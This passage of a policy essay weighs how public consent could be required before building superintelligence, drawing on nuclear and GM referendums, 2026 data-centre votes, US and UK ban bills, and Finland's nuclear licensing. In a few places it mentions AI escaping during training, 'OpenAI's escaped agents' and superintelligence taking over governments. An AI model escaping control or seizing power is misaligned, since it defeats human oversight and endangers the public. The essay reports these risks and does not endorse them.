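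If superintelligence had to wait for public consent, some people it could have saved would die before the public agreed. *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, warns of lost medical breakthroughs, slower science and higher costs for families. *Do We Need a Reboot?*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, says that people who fear AI often overlook the downsides of a pause. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, points to progress AI is already driving in medicine, materials and climate research.

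Castro's examples come from systems that the Statement would leave legal. Tegmark makes the same point with AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold far better than any person can and does not pursue other goals that would be cause for worry. He would rather use controllable tools like this for 20 years and then build superintelligence safely than rush to build it in three.

Requiring public consent is harder to defend once scientists agree that a superintelligence is safe than while its safety is in doubt, and only then does the requirement make a difference. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent a fifth of those deaths beyond what narrower tools could prevent, each year of public refusal would lead to two million avoidable deaths with no gain in safety, including the deaths of many people who supported building it.

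Supporters of the condition can reply that voters are also at risk of cancer, so a public offered this bargain would probably take it, as the parents of 1954 did. If the public still refused, it would have to be for something that a cure can't replace, such as self-government. But the loss would remain, and supporters should admit that they are willing to accept it.

### Ball's case that no version would work

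Ball, who was then at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, takes superintelligence seriously. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that something he would call superintelligence was 80% or even 90% likely within 20 years. But he puts the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, so a safeguard doesn't have to be very dangerous for him to think it worse than the risk it is meant to prevent.

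Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes the core of his original post, and he filled in the steps in the debate with Tegmark:

1. A ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and any workable definition will also catch systems that people want.
2. Nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it.
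3. So a ban that can be lifted needs a "sanctioned venue and institution" where somebody is allowed to build it.
4. That institution would be a monopoly, and to keep everyone else out it would need the backing of the world's governments, which already have armies and police.

Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". He most fears a small ruling group with doubtful legitimacy and a large underclass with little control over their lives, and he thinks licensing schemes make that outcome more likely.

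Events have lent some support to his worry about definitions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can already automate AI research. Their bill has no consent condition, but one would also need a definition, because voters have to know what they are permitting.

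Mowshowitz's account includes three replies to Ball. The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people must learn that others share their concern before they can work out a plan. He also asked why the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Ball granted that Alexander's comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense, but still couldn't see how safety research would continue under the ban. Tegmark made his comparison with child labour, and Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out. Mowshowitz himself objected that Ball offered only two options, a world body with unchecked power or superintelligence as soon as anyone can build it. If those were the only two, he added, the second was hardly attractive either.

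Alexander and Tegmark explain why a statement may come before a plan, but neither supplies the plan. Mowshowitz is right that a third option might exist. The most plausible one is a body that inspects but doesn't build, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites without owning nuclear weapons. It would need much less power than the monopoly Ball describes, but it wouldn't settle who does the safety research.

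The second step in Ball's argument is about proving safety, so it isn't an objection to asking for consent. If anything, consent would help with the sanctioned monopoly he fears, since it is surely better if the public can refuse to let the monopoly proceed. But a body strong enough to stop everyone else might also be strong enough to ignore a refusal.

China is a harder problem for the consent condition than for the safety condition. ITIF says that China will not stop developing advanced AI just because America does. Tegmark replies that the Chinese Communist Party likes control and would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. He says Musk told him about a 2023 meeting where Musk warned senior officials that a superintelligence, not the party, would end up running China. Within a month, according to Tegmark, China brought in its first AI regulations. But once scientists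 know how to control a superintelligence, the party loses that reason for holding back, and if American voters then said no, they would restrain only America.

A treaty could deal with this if it covered both conditions from the start. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a ban would need strict enforcement and cites the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for checking compliance. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* draws the opposite lesson, because the Soviet Union ignored the biological weapons treaty and raced ahead. But that treaty had no inspectors, unlike the later chemical weapons treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a treaty that relies on several kinds of verification.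 They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will doesn't exist yet. Governments that want such a treaty to require public consent would have to secure agreement before anyone solves the problem of control, while Beijing still has its own reason to sign.

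## Consent by referendum

A referendum is the most direct way to ask for public consent, because every eligible voter answers the same question and enough no votes can stop the project. No country has held one on superintelligence, but several have held them on nuclear power or genetic engineering. In 2026, dozens of American communities voted on the data centres that AI companies need.

### Kinds of referendum

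A mandatory referendum is one that a constitution or law requires. An optional referendum happens only if somebody calls it, such as a government or a group of legislators. A number of citizens may also call one, according to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections. The result may be binding or advisory. The Venice Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), written by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, also lists a type in between, which obliges a government to put a bill to parliament.

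Only a binding referendum gives voters the power to refuse, so an advisory one is a form of consultation, even if every party promises to respect the result. Optional referendums have a different weakness, because whoever can call one can also wait for a favourable time or never call it. A ban that itself required a binding referendum before anyone could lift it would most closely match the Statement's second condition, but the vote would also have to be free. Kazakhstan's authoritarian government won a referendum on nuclear power in 2024, and the result may be poor evidence of consent.

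Somebody had to call each of the nine votes below, and only Sweden's was advisory.

| Vote | Called by | What voters were deciding | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Parliament | Whether to approve a law allowing nuclear power, starting with the Zwentendorf plant | 64% | 50.5% no |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Parliament | Which of three plans for phasing out nuclear power to adopt | 76% | Option 1: 18.9%; option 2: 39.1%; option 3: 38.7% |
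| Italy, November 1987 | Petition | Whether to repeal three legal provisions that supported nuclear power | 65% | 72% to 81% yes |
| Switzerland, June 1998 | Petition | Whether to ban genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms, and patents on modified animals and plants | 41% | 67% no |
| Switzerland, November 2005 | Petition | Whether to keep modified crops and animals off farms for five years | 42% | 56% yes |
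| Italy, June 2011 | Petition | Whether to repeal the law allowing new nuclear plants | 55% | 94% yes |
| Taiwan, November 2018 | Petition | Whether to repeal a clause closing all nuclear plants by 2025 | 55% | 59% yes |
| Taiwan, December 2021 | Petition | Whether to resume building a fourth nuclear plant | 41% | 53% no |
| Taiwan, August 2025 | Legislature | Whether to run the Maanshan nuclear plant if regulators found it safe | 30% | 74% yes, but too few votes to pass |

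### What the options left out

Austrians had the clearest choice, because the reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, was ready to run and a yes vote would have let its owners switch it on. Voters rejected this by 30,068 votes out of almost 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power stations within six weeks, and the plant has never operated.

Swedes had a harder task, because all three options promised to phase out nuclear power eventually. Options 1 and 2 both let the power companies finish and use 12 reactors, and Option 2 added public ownership. Option 3 would have closed the six reactors already running within ten years. The result was unclear, because about 97% of voters backed some kind of phase-out but 58% chose an option that allowed more reactors first. Parliament had to interpret this, and chose 2010 as the closing date. Meanwhile, Sweden finished all 12 reactors.

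Italian petitioners can only ask voters to repeal an existing law, so in 1987 opponents of nuclear power could not ask whether Italy should have it. Their three questions instead proposed repealing provisions that let the national government choose plant sites when regions failed to, provided payments to towns that accepted a plant, and allowed the state electricity company to join nuclear projects abroad. Repealing these provisions would not have closed any reactors, but the government took the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and Italy had shut its last plants by 1990.

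The two Swiss petitions differed in scope as well as duration. Drug companies and scientists fought the 1998 proposal hard because it would have ended research on genetically modified mice. The 2005 petition, which did not restrict research and proposed only a five-year moratorium, won in every canton. A proposal to postpone superintelligence but keep narrower AI tools is more like the second petition.

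Taiwan's 2025 referendum question about a nuclear plant is the nearest precedent for the wording of a superintelligence vote, because it paired public approval with confirmation from the authorities that there were no safety concerns. This let people support the plant without judging for themselves whether it was safe. But anyone who liked nuclear power and distrusted the regulator had no good answer. The question also used the phrase "continue operating", although the plant's last reactor had shut down three months earlier.

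### Parties and accidents

People's votes in a referendum often depend on what they think of the politicians behind the question. Before the Austrian vote, Bruno Kreisky, the Social Democratic chancellor, hinted that he might resign if he lost. That gave conservatives who liked nuclear power a reason to vote against it. The margin was so small that about 15,000 such voters changing sides could have decided the result. Kreisky lost the referendum but stayed in office, and he won a bigger majority the next year.

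In Sweden, party rivalry helped shape the ballot. The Social Democrats did not want to campaign for the same option as the conservative Moderates, so they wrote their own, with a clause on public ownership that the Moderates could not accept.

The clearest evidence of party influence comes from Taiwan in 2021. On the same day as the nuclear question, voters decided whether to ban pork containing a feed additive, whether to hold referendums alongside elections, and whether to move a planned gas terminal away from an algal reef. The main opposition party supported all four proposals and the governing party opposed them all. Support for the four proposals ranged only from 47.2% to 49.0%. Opinions on such different subjects are unlikely to have matched so closely without party influence. If support for building superintelligence became identified with one party, a referendum might mostly measure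 how people felt about that party.

Accidents also affect votes. Sweden's parties agreed to hold a referendum after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Italians voted in 1987, 18 months after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster. Silvio Berlusconi's government, which wanted new reactors, tried to prevent the 2011 vote by suspending its plans, but a court let it go ahead. Taiwan's 2018 vote followed an accidental blackout in August 2017 that cut off millions of homes and made people worry about losing power stations.

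An accident is evidence about risk, so it would be wrong to dismiss votes that follow one as panic. But that evidence doesn't change much between the third month and the eighteenth, while the fear probably does, so the result may depend on when the vote is held. A vote on superintelligence would have the same problem if it were held just after an AI system had cured a disease or crippled a hospital.

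### Whether governments kept to the results

Austria has kept to its referendum result for 48 years. Some politicians wanted to reverse it in the early 1980s, but they gave up after Chernobyl, and in 1997 parliament voted unanimously to stay out of nuclear power.

Sweden's parliament kept its promise for a while and then dropped it. By 2010, when the last reactor was due to close, only two of the 12 had shut. That June, parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Six reactors are still running, the same number as on the day of the referendum.

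Taiwan's government followed the wording of the 2018 referendum result but defeated its apparent purpose. It dropped the clause that required reactors to close by 2025, but let each reactor's licence run out, and the last one closed in May 2025. A referendum that August on reopening one plant failed because of an approval quorum, which in Taiwan requires the yes votes to reach a quarter of all registered voters. Supporters needed just over 5 million votes and got 4.3 million. Three months later the economics ministry nonetheless accepted the state power company's finding that a restart was feasible, and preparations to reopen the plant began.

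Italy's government is trying for a second time to bring back nuclear power. In 2025 Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved a draft law to do so, arguing that modern reactors differ from the ones voters rejected. A company could likewise argue that its new kind of AI differs from what voters rejected in an earlier referendum on superintelligence.

Swiss voters approved the moratorium for five years, but Parliament has extended it repeatedly, most recently to the end of 2030, when it will be 25 years old. Opponents could have forced a new referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures, but nobody did, so the extensions rest on voters' acquiescence rather than their explicit consent.

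Legal force alone doesn't explain this record. The advisory Swedish vote influenced policy for decades, while Taiwan's government worked around a binding one. A clear question seems to have helped in Austria, because it was easy to see whether anyone had switched the reactor on.

### AI on the ballot in 2026

Most of the AI-related questions that reached American voters in 2026 were about data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local contests on 3 November for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. Voters favoured limits in 40 of them, passing 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans, and defeating 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Six earlier votes in 2026 had also gone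 against data centres, and Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to vote in December.

A yes meant restriction in some of these places and permission in others. Redbud Consulting's results tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), recodes every answer as "restrict" or "allow" so that they can be compared. This mixture makes the results more informative. The political scientists Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan argued in *Demanding Choices* (1998) that voters who are unsure about a measure tend to vote no. If that habit had driven the November results, bans would have failed along with rezoning plans. Instead, voters approved bans and rejected rezoning, so most of them probably knew which answer meant restriction.

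The 40 to 1 score probably exaggerates opposition nationwide, since many of the contests took place where opponents had already organised. Elsewhere, officials and courts kept questions off the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax breaks for a data centre. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed an ordinance that petitioners wanted to put to a vote, and the mayor said the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

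Few of these voters were probably thinking about superintelligence. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reported concern about energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasised utility costs and pollution. A voter could object to a local data center on all these grounds and still welcome a superintelligence that ran somewhere else.

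Some of the measures, however, create small consent conditions. Grove City, Ohio, will now need voters' approval for any development that exceeds 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, adopted a similar rule for projects costing more than $450 million at one site. Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval and other conditions* describes a petition for the 2028 ballot that would require approval from two-thirds of the local electorate, as well as guarantees about water and electricity bills. Like the Statement, the petition combines technical conditions with a public one. But inspectors can measure power and water use, while there is no agreed way to measure superintelligence.

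Campaigners have found it harder to get questions about AI onto statewide ballots. Organisers in Ohio needed 413,487 signatures for a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, and in June they put off their attempt until 2027. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* describes a proposal that would have required large AI companies to plan how to monitor and shut down their systems. The proposal was more closely related to superintelligence than any data centre measure, but it did not reach a vote.

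OpenAI filed a ballot initiative on children and AI in California to rival one from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The two sides then merged their proposals, as Common Sense Media (2026) announced in January. If two conflicting measures both pass in California, the one with more yes votes becomes law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A company facing a strict measure can therefore sponsor a milder one and hope it gets more votes.

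Minnesota legislators proposed asking voters whether the state constitution should say that AI "does not have the right to free speech". Bomboy (2026), in *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*, describes the dispute over what the amendment would do. Senator Erin Maye Quade, a sponsor, wanted to stop companies from using free speech as a defence when a chatbot harms someone. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression replied that AI is a tool people use to write and do research, and that those people have rights. Someone who voted yes to deny rights to chatbots could unintentionally weaken the rights of people who write with them. Minnesotans did not vote on the proposal. The only amendment on their November ballot was about school funding, according to Kritzer's (2026) voter guide, *Election 2026*.

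### Drafting a superintelligence question

Suppose a country has banned superintelligence, scientists now agree that somebody could build it safely, and the government asks the public for permission. The ballot paper might read:

> Should Parliament repeal the law that bans the development of superintelligence?
>
> Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. If most votes are yes, licensed companies may develop it. If not, the ban stays.

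This draft tries to follow the Venice Commission, which wants questions that voters can answer with a yes or a no, a clear statement of the legal effect, and no mention of presumed consequences that might steer people. The last rule would keep the question from mentioning either cures for cancer or human extinction. *Should we build ASI*, a website with a mock global vote, instead presents visitors with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance that everyone dies. This is a good thought experiment, but a real electorate is unlikely to have odds that experts agree on.

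Plain language would help too. Ballotpedia's *The Average 2026 Ballot Measure Is Written at a Graduate-School Reading Level* (2026) covers the titles of 164 statewide measures. A citizens' assembly might also expose confusions in a draft like this one. Ireland has used such assemblies to work through difficult subjects before a referendum.

A yes to the draft question is consent. Small changes give the same word a different meaning:

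| Question | Law before the vote | What a yes means | What happens if the proposal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should Parliament repeal the ban on superintelligence? | Ban | Permission to build | The ban stays |
| Should Parliament ban superintelligence? | No ban | Refusal | Companies may build |
| Should companies have to prove superintelligence safe before building it? | No ban | A demand for proof, with no view on whether to build it afterwards | Companies may build without proof |

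The third question would probably pass easily, and a company that later met the safety standard might present the result as public buy-in. But someone who never wanted superintelligence could have voted yes to make it harder to build.

The default matters most when few people vote, because the same opinions can then lead to opposite laws. Under Taiwan's rule, a proposal needs more yes votes than no votes, and the yes votes must come from more than a quarter of the electorate. Suppose that out of 1,000 registered voters, 600 stay at home, 220 oppose superintelligence and 180 want it. A proposal to repeal an existing ban gets 180 yes votes and fails, so the ban stays. If there is no ban and the same people vote on introducing one, the proposal gets 220 yes votes. That is a majority of those voting but falls short of the quorum, so companies may go ahead.

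The Venice Commission advises against approval quorums in general but accepts them for matters of fundamental constitutional significance. There is a good case that a vote to lift a ban on superintelligence would qualify. The case is weaker for a vote to impose the ban, since a later vote could undo it.

Changing the definition of "superintelligence" can also change what people have agreed to. Even the Statement's supporters use the word differently. In a comment that Hardin reprints, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt associates it with AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes money from advertising. A voter who understood the word that way would be answering a different question from the one on the ballot.

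The definition in a ban is also too broad to define a permission. A ban needs only a lower limit, because everything above the limit is illegal. If voters lift the ban, they permit everything above that limit, from a system slightly better than the best human experts to one that nobody could understand. A permission therefore needs an upper limit. Altman and Brockman's proposal for limits that loosen in stages could supply one, if voters rather than laboratories had to approve each stage.

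The word "development" matters for a similar reason. Austrians could let engineers finish a reactor and still refuse to start it, because an unfuelled reactor is harmless. But an AI system may become dangerous during training, before release, as OpenAI's escaped agents suggest, so a vote on whether to switch on a finished superintelligence could come too late.

### How far the precedents reach

Voters in all these referendums disagreed about the risks, but unlike voters in a first referendum on superintelligence, they knew of working examples of the technology. West Germany and Switzerland, which border Austria, were already running reactors when Austria voted in 1978, and American farmers had been growing genetically modified crops for two years when the Swiss first voted.

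The earlier votes were also national decisions about mostly national projects, though even these votes had limits. Austria kept its reactor off but later received some of the heaviest Chernobyl fallout in western Europe. Lithuania held a referendum in 2008 on keeping its Ignalina nuclear plant open longer. About 91% voted yes, but turnout was 48%, below the 50% the law required, and the government had already promised, when the country joined the European Union, to close the plant. It closed at the end of 2009. A country that had signed a treaty against superintelligence might likewise vote to build it and still be obliged not to.

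Most importantly, people could usually change their minds. Sweden dropped its phase-out, Taiwan voted on nuclear power three times in seven years, and the Swiss could end their moratorium next year. Nuclear waste and escaped genes can remain long after a vote to stop, but a government can still close a reactor or stop farmers planting a crop. A decision to build superintelligence may be irreversible, which is a strong reason to ask voters to approve one level of capability at a time, while a no vote could still stop the work.

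## Consent by vote of a legislature

The public usually consents through the representatives it elects. In April 1990, British MPs voted 364 to 193 to let scientists experiment on human embryos during the first 14 days of development. Britain never held a referendum on the question, and the 14-day limit has lasted for more than three decades.

Unlike a referendum, a legislature can also question witnesses, amend a proposal, attach conditions to its approval and return to the subject a year later. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his hard work, and a question as technical as superintelligence seems to call for judgement. Voters who dislike the decision can vote for someone else at the next election.

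The usual reply is that voters hardly ever choose representatives on this question. Suppose 55 out of 100 voters elect a party that promises cheaper housing and also favours building superintelligence. Thirty of them want the housing but oppose building superintelligence, and 35 of the other 45 voters oppose it too. The party has won fairly, although 65 of the 100 voters oppose what it is about to permit. Something like this is likely wherever AI is one issue among many. The 2026 American midterms may have shown that voters were unhappy about AI, but not what they would allow.

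Legislators may not be ready for the question either. Sanders, whose own bills rely on Congress, told reporters in March 2026 that he feared it was "totally unprepared for the magnitude of the changes" (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

### A moratorium with a way out

The bill Sanders was presenting that day was the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214. Its findings quote the Statement on Superintelligence, including the words "strong public buy-in". But findings only give Congress's reasons for acting and are not binding.

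The binding part would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. This covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the power supply or liquid cooling that dense racks of chips need. The moratorium would end only when Congress had done four things, in one law or several:

1. It must ensure that the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release. The products must be safe and effective, and must not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
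2. It must ensure that workers benefit from AI, with policies to prevent job losses and to share the companies' wealth with the American people.
3. It must set terms for any data centre built afterwards. The centre may not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and it must create union jobs. Affected communities must have the power to approve or reject it.
4. It must expressly terminate the moratorium in one of these laws.

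Suppose Congress passed a law on product approval in 2027, one on workers in 2028 and one on data centres in 2029. A construction company might argue that the requirements had all been met and start building. The fourth requirement would prevent this by keeping the moratorium in place until Congress declared it over. Congress would therefore decide when the conditions in S. 4214 had been met, whereas the Statement doesn't specify who decides this for its own.

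The public has a smaller role, and none of the tests covers whether Americans want superintelligence at all. Communities would have the power to refuse a data centre, so their approval would count as consent, but only to the building. The bill doesn't define an affected community or specify whether the residents or their council would decide. A town might turn down a data centre because of the noise, and the company could then train the same model in the next county.

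The bill would also still allow a superintelligence to be built. Existing data centres could keep running, and the federal review applies only before a product's release, so a company that used its superintelligence only in-house might never need approval.

### Two bans without one

By September Sanders had moved from a moratorium that could be lifted to a permanent ban. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any AI that could match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could disempower humanity. This threshold is lower than the Statement's, so the ban would also cover some systems that the Statement would leave legal. Individuals could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The summary gives no condition for lifting the ban, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders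 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes it as permanent. Although Sanders appealed to people throughout the world, under his bill Congress would decide without asking them.

The same bill would temporarily pause work on less powerful systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would end, without another vote by Congress, once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department.

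The British bill is just as final. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that can seriously damage national security because it can subvert or overpower the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developing one, even recklessly, would carry a sentence of up to life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

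None of the draft's 42 clauses provides for lifting the ban or gives it an expiry date. The draft's time limits apply to orders against particular companies. For instance, a minister could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, and would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing the order. Scientific progress wouldn't end the ban either, because a superintelligence that always obeyed its owner could still be capable of overpowering the police and so would still meet the definition. Anyone who wanted to build it would need Parliament to pass another act.

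### A bill can fail without a vote

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, he told the Commons that nobody knew how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and that a British superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

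The government doesn't support the bill, but it hasn't ruled out legislation. Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. In February 2026, Lord Leong had told the House of Lords that the government would legislate "where necessary" but without stifling innovation, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026).

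The bill's second reading, the first stage at which MPs debate a bill's principles and can vote on them, was due on Friday 13 November. Published reports don't make clear what happened that day, but the bill most likely got no debate. Backbench bills that aren't high on the day's agenda seldom go further unless everyone agrees to them, as Parallel Parliament explains, and any MP can prevent agreement by shouting "Object". On one Friday in July 2025, MPs postponed at least four bills this way. Parallel Parliament's record of *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025) shows that they put off debate on one, the Climate and Nature Bill, for more than ten months.

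Kerry McCarthy, an MP who was once the whip in charge of Friday sittings, said in a June 2026 debate that she would struggle to explain how some backbench bills are handled. She suggested that this treatment destroyed constituents' faith in Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Westminster Hall* (2026).

When a bill fails this way, constituents never learn how their own MP would have voted. Parliament has neither approved superintelligence nor refused it. Because Britain has no ban, companies may continue their work, so Parliament's silence is a form of acquiescence. If Britain had a ban, a shout of "Object" could likewise stop a backbencher's bill to repeal it.

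### Finland's nuclear law

Finland has the closest working precedent for asking a legislature first. Under its Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, a company that wants to build a nuclear power plant goes through these steps:

1. The company asks the government for a "decision in principle". The nuclear safety authority makes a preliminary assessment, and the ministry holds a public hearing and consults neighbouring municipalities.
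2. The council of the municipality that would host the plant decides whether it is in favour. If it isn't, the government can't approve the plant.
3. The government decides whether the plant would serve "the overall good of society". It considers the need for energy, the site, the environment and the waste.
4. Parliament upholds the government's decision or overturns it, but can't amend it.
5. If Parliament upholds the decision, the company can apply to the government for a licence to build and, later, another to operate.

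This resembles the Statement's two conditions. The government can't approve a plant if the evidence suggests that nobody could build it safely, and elected politicians, both local and national, must also want it.

Finland's Parliament has used its power to refuse a nuclear reactor. In 1993 the government approved what would have been the country's fifth reactor, but that September Parliament overturned the decision by 107 votes to 90. Parliament approved a second application in May 2002, two general elections later, by 107 votes to 92. The Greens left the governing coalition in protest. The reactor, Olkiluoto 3, began regular production in 2023, about 14 years late.

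The two elections partly answer the complaint that voters don't choose representatives on such questions. After 1993, Finns knew that another application might come, and they could look up how their MP had voted. Voters in a country that had refused superintelligence would be in a similar position.

The local veto may also have made decisions last longer. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki, where Olkiluoto stands, voted 20 to 7 to host a permanent store for used nuclear fuel. Parliament approved the plan the next year by 159 votes to 3, and Finland has since built the store. The United States let Nevada's governor veto a similar store at Yucca Mountain, but Congress could override the veto and did so in July 2002. Nevada kept fighting, the Obama administration abandoned the project, and the site has never taken any waste. Consent was not the only difference, since Eurajoki already had two reactors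 and the tax revenue from them, while Nevada had no nuclear power stations.

Finland's procedure is harder to copy for superintelligence. MPs in 1993 and 2002 were considering one more reactor in a country that already had four. A reactor also has a fairly obvious host municipality, whereas a superintelligence would affect many places besides the town with the data centre.

An ordinary act establishes the procedure, so any later majority can change it. The government that took office in 2023 set out to rewrite the act, partly to make small reactors easier to license.

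### Before or after development

Austria's voters had to decide about a reactor that was already finished and paid for. Finnish law tries to avoid this by barring the applicant, until Parliament has voted, from making commitments large enough to limit the politicians' freedom to say no.

The American bills differ on when review would begin. S. 4214 would require federal approval before release. The later bill would require companies to submit plans before they develop advanced AI and to get final approval before they deploy it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The earlier check matters more for superintelligence, because a system might escape during training and a company that had spent billions would press hard for permission to use it.

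Legislators who vote early know less about what they are permitting. Finland handles this problem by leaving the later licences to the government, which decides once it has detailed designs. That works for reactors because the remaining questions are mostly technical. With AI, the later stages could reveal abilities that would have changed legislators' minds, so they would need to vote again before work went further.

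### Handing the decision to an agency

Few legislators could judge a safety case for a superintelligence, so they would probably create an agency to do it. That agency, like the FDA for AI that Tegmark proposed, could settle only the Statement's first condition, because officials can't consent on the public's behalf.

A weakness of the Sanders-Casar bill is that a president could hasten or delay the end of its pause without Congress voting on whether the pause should end. The president would choose the head of the new department, subject to the Senate's approval, and could influence how quickly it hired staff and how strict its rules were. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported. A president with that view could appoint people who would write lenient rules and end the pause within months, while a more cautious president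 could keep it going for years by leaving posts empty.

Congress could keep the decision for itself and ask the agency only for a recommendation. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote. But a law could provide that the agency's permission had no effect until both chambers passed a bill approving it and the president signed it.

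ControlAI's draft contains two ways for Parliament to check a minister's decisions. Most regulations would be subject to the negative procedure, under which they stand unless MPs or peers vote to annul them. But both Houses would have to vote in favour before the minister could add to the list of AI skills that count as warning signs of superintelligence. Permission to build superintelligence should also require a vote in favour, because under the negative procedure a busy Parliament could permit it by doing nothing.

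### Expiry dates

An expiry date has opposite effects on a ban and on a permission. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In 2004 it let the ban lapse, and gun makers could sell the weapons again without a vote to allow it. If a ban on superintelligence had an expiry date, companies could likewise wait for it, then build superintelligence if a divided legislature failed to renew the ban.

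When a permission expires, the builder has to ask again. Finland's parliament approved another reactor at Olkiluoto in 2010, on condition that the company apply for a construction licence within five years. The company didn't apply, and the approval lapsed in 2015. A permission that expires suits superintelligence better, at least before anyone has built it, because a legislature that had changed its mind could decline to renew it.

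In December 2015 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create babies from genetically edited embryos. The ban was a clause in an annual spending law, so it has lasted only because Congress has renewed it every year. But most members were voting to fund the government, and few voters can have known about the clause. If Congress repealed a ban on superintelligence in one sentence of a thousand-page budget, that would be weak evidence that the public had agreed. A recorded vote on a separate bill would be better evidence.

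### Why one legislature can't easily bind the next

A legislature can't stop its successors from repealing a law, even one meant to be permanent. In Britain this follows from the sovereignty of Parliament, and in the United States the Supreme Court accepted the general principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). A later Congress could therefore repeal the Sanders-Casar ban. It could also end the moratorium in S. 4214 without protecting workers or consulting towns as the bill's tests require, provided that the new law clearly overrode the old one.

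So the permanent bans and the conditional moratorium differ less than they seem to, because all three would last until a majority voted to end them, though opponents in the US Senate can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 of 100 votes. The tests would still have some political use, since members who ignored them would have to explain why.

Supporters of a ban might want its repeal to require a supermajority. An ordinary law can't guarantee this. Under Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011, an early election normally needed the votes of two-thirds of all MPs. On 28 October 2019 Boris Johnson's government sought an early election and fell well short of that number. The next day it introduced a short bill that set an election date and needed only a simple majority, and the Commons passed it within hours.

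A constitutional amendment would be much harder to get around. In the United States, it needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and the approval of 38 states. But lifting the ban would require the same majorities, so 13 states could keep it in place even if the other 37 wanted it lifted. Fukuyama criticized this kind of blocking power as "vetocracy".

Sweden and Finland have a more promising rule for changing their constitutions. Parliament normally has to approve a change twice, with a general election in between, and in Finland the second vote needs a two-thirds majority. A country could require the same before lifting a ban on superintelligence. Voters would then know that parliament was going to vote again, candidates would have to say how they would vote, and the new members could claim to have been chosen with the question in mind. The rule would need constitutional protection,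 because otherwise a majority could repeal it and then lift the ban. Britain has no written constitution, so MPs there could repeal the rule whenever they wanted.

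## Consent by citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is a body of ordinary people chosen by lot who hear evidence on a question, deliberate, and then recommend or decide something. Its members would have time to learn about superintelligence, unlike most voters in a referendum. They would also serve only for this question, whereas MPs are elected to deal with everything for several years and may have been chosen for their views on other issues, such as housing.

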